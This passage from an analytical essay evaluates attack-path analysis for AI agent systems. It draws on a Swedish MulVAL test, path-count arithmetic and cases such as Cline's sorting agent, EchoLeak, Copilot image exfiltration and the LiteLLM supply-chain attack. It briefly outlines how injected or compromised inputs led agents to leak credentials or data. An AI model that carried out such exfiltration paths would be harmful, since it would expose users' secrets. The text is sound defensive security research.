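Even after Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL failed to predict 27 of the 40 successful attacks, because it modeled a break-in over the network as giving an attacker only limited access. It predicted all 40 once they corrected that too, but by then they knew which flaws the attackers had used. Under a looser standard that counted any access to a machine, MulVAL with the added flaws also predicted all 40, but it flagged the vast majority of the machines that the attackers hadn't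 taken as well.

The researchers answer several objections to their test. Some of the 74 machines that withstood two days of attack might have been compromised in a longer one, but that doesn't explain the 34 that were compromised despite the prediction. The networks were unusually weak, with some machines not updated for a decade and simulated users who opened every attachment, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to a real company. But old, well-known flaws should have made prediction easier.

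Sommestad and Sandström didn't test patch times or tool counts on the same networks, so their result can't show that the counts would have done better. They cite earlier research in which scanners like theirs found only about half of the flaws in a network. A patch time based on the same scanner would have missed the same flaws.

They believed theirs was the first test of an attack-graph tool against observed attacks. Later evaluations often test something easier. *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026) measures how well programs recover paths from computer-generated graphs, which doesn't show whether a graph of a real system is right. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment* used a Turing test, which at best shows that a tool's assessments resemble those of human experts, so a tool that overlooks the same step as the experts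 would still pass.

### Where path diagrams go wrong

A diagram of Cline's attack paths could easily have missed the one to the publishing credentials. The sorting agent's listed permissions let it read the code and write in problem reports, and neither gives access to those credentials. The path went through the shared storage, which any workflow in a GitHub repository can use even if its developers never mention it.

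A company can roughly estimate how many paths it has missed by having two analysts work separately. Suppose one finds 20 paths and the other finds 15, with 10 paths found by both. The second analyst found half of the first one's paths, so those 15 are probably about half of all the paths, giving a total of about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they found 25, so about 5 are missing. The estimate is too low if both analysts tend to overlook the same paths, as they might if they worked from the same catalogue of attacks.

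Analysts also disagree about how serious a known step is. Microsoft gave the EchoLeak flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Many attack-graph tools convert severity scores into probabilities, although the scores don't measure probability. If a tool divided the score by ten, a path with three such steps would have an 80% chance of success under Microsoft's score and 42% under the database's.

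In *HAVE*, Sammartino and Pasquini (2026) instead measured how often known exploits worked on test machines with particular protections, then used the results in a simulated network of five machines. The estimated chance that an attacker would reach the target fell by 38% where existing protections had made a flaw nearly harmless, and rose by 132% where a flaw's severity score had been too low. Estimates from scores alone also varied 4.6-fold depending on how the researchers converted scores into probabilities, and using the measurements reduced this to 1.12-fold. The greater consistency is an improvement, but a simulation of five machines can't show that the estimates match the rate of real break-ins.

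The number of paths can also grow beyond what anyone can read. MulVAL found 495,360 for the eight Swedish networks. An AI agent with only a few tools can have thousands. Suppose outsiders can write to five places that an agent reads, the agent has six tools and data can leave in four ways. If an attack can use up to three different tools in any order, there are

5 × (6 + 30 + 120) × 4 = 3,120

paths, and a seventh tool raises the number to 5,180. A count of paths is therefore a poor measure of risk. The growth matters less to an analyst who is looking for cuts, since all of these paths still end at the same four exits, unless the new tool is itself a fifth.

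Diagrams also go out of date, sometimes without any change by the company. A month before Cline set up its sorting agent, GitHub changed how it clears shared storage, which made one step of Khan's path much easier. An agent's permissions can even change during a task, as when an employee lets the mail assistant open another folder. A diagram of the agent's permissions at the start of the task leaves out any paths created by the new permission. A diagram of every permission the agent might receive includes those paths, but it also includes many whose steps are never all possible at the same time.

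Companies that sell attack-path software often advertise that most weaknesses are dead ends, and that customers can block most paths by fixing a few choke points where many paths meet. These claims describe the vendor's map of possible attacks, which can be wrong. In the Swedish test, MulVAL in effect labelled 119 machines as dead ends for anyone who wanted full control, but attackers took over 34 of them. The claims would be more convincing if vendors also published how often attackers had broken into customers' systems through a supposed dead end.

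### Cuts that need no probabilities

Someone who favours attack-path analysis could accept all of this and reply that when software enforces a cut, such as the block on outside mail, the analyst doesn't have to predict how often an attack will fool the model or which path an attacker will choose.

The LiteLLM attack supports this reply. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a notice from a Turkish university, includes the company's statement that users of its official packaged server weren't affected, because the server installs preset versions of its components. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the attack fetched the latest version automatically. The rest were set to install a specific version, so the poisoned release couldn't reach them. Their owners didn't need to foresee that criminals would take over a security scanner. A cut can therefore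 stop an attack that nobody has modelled, as long as the attack depends on the step that the cut removes.

The guarantee, however, covers only the paths on the map. Copilot's rule blocking images from addresses that Microsoft hadn't approved was a cut of this kind. It worked as designed, but one of the approved services would forward a request to an outside address, so an analyst who had marked the rule as a cut would have wrongly declared the path closed. At Cline, deleting the stolen credential would have been a complete cut, but the staff mistakenly believed they had deleted it.

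Companies can catch some of these mistakes by testing the cut directly, for example by trying to use the old credential. Cline now requires such a check. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports a new release process with isolated environments, which should keep a compromised tool away from the publishing credentials. LiteLLM could test this by replacing the scanner with a harmless program and checking what that program can reach.

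### A test that could compare the measures

To compare path analysis with the counts, researchers would have to record the results of both for many AI systems, then track which systems attackers compromise. Suppose attackers compromise 3% of the systems with an uncut path in a year and 1% of those without one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 770 systems in each group. The five cases above are too few for this comparison, and they aren't a random sample.

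The researchers would also have to find compromises that nobody announces. The industrial security firm Dragos has tried one way of doing this, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent widely used AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique web address and decoy login details, and watched for anyone who used them. Outsiders opened the addresses and tried the login details, so the secrets had leaked somewhere between the prompt and the provider.

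The same decoys could go into the document stores of the 1,540 systems in the comparison. They would reveal thefts where someone tried to use the stolen information, but they wouldn't detect slanted advice or false bank details.
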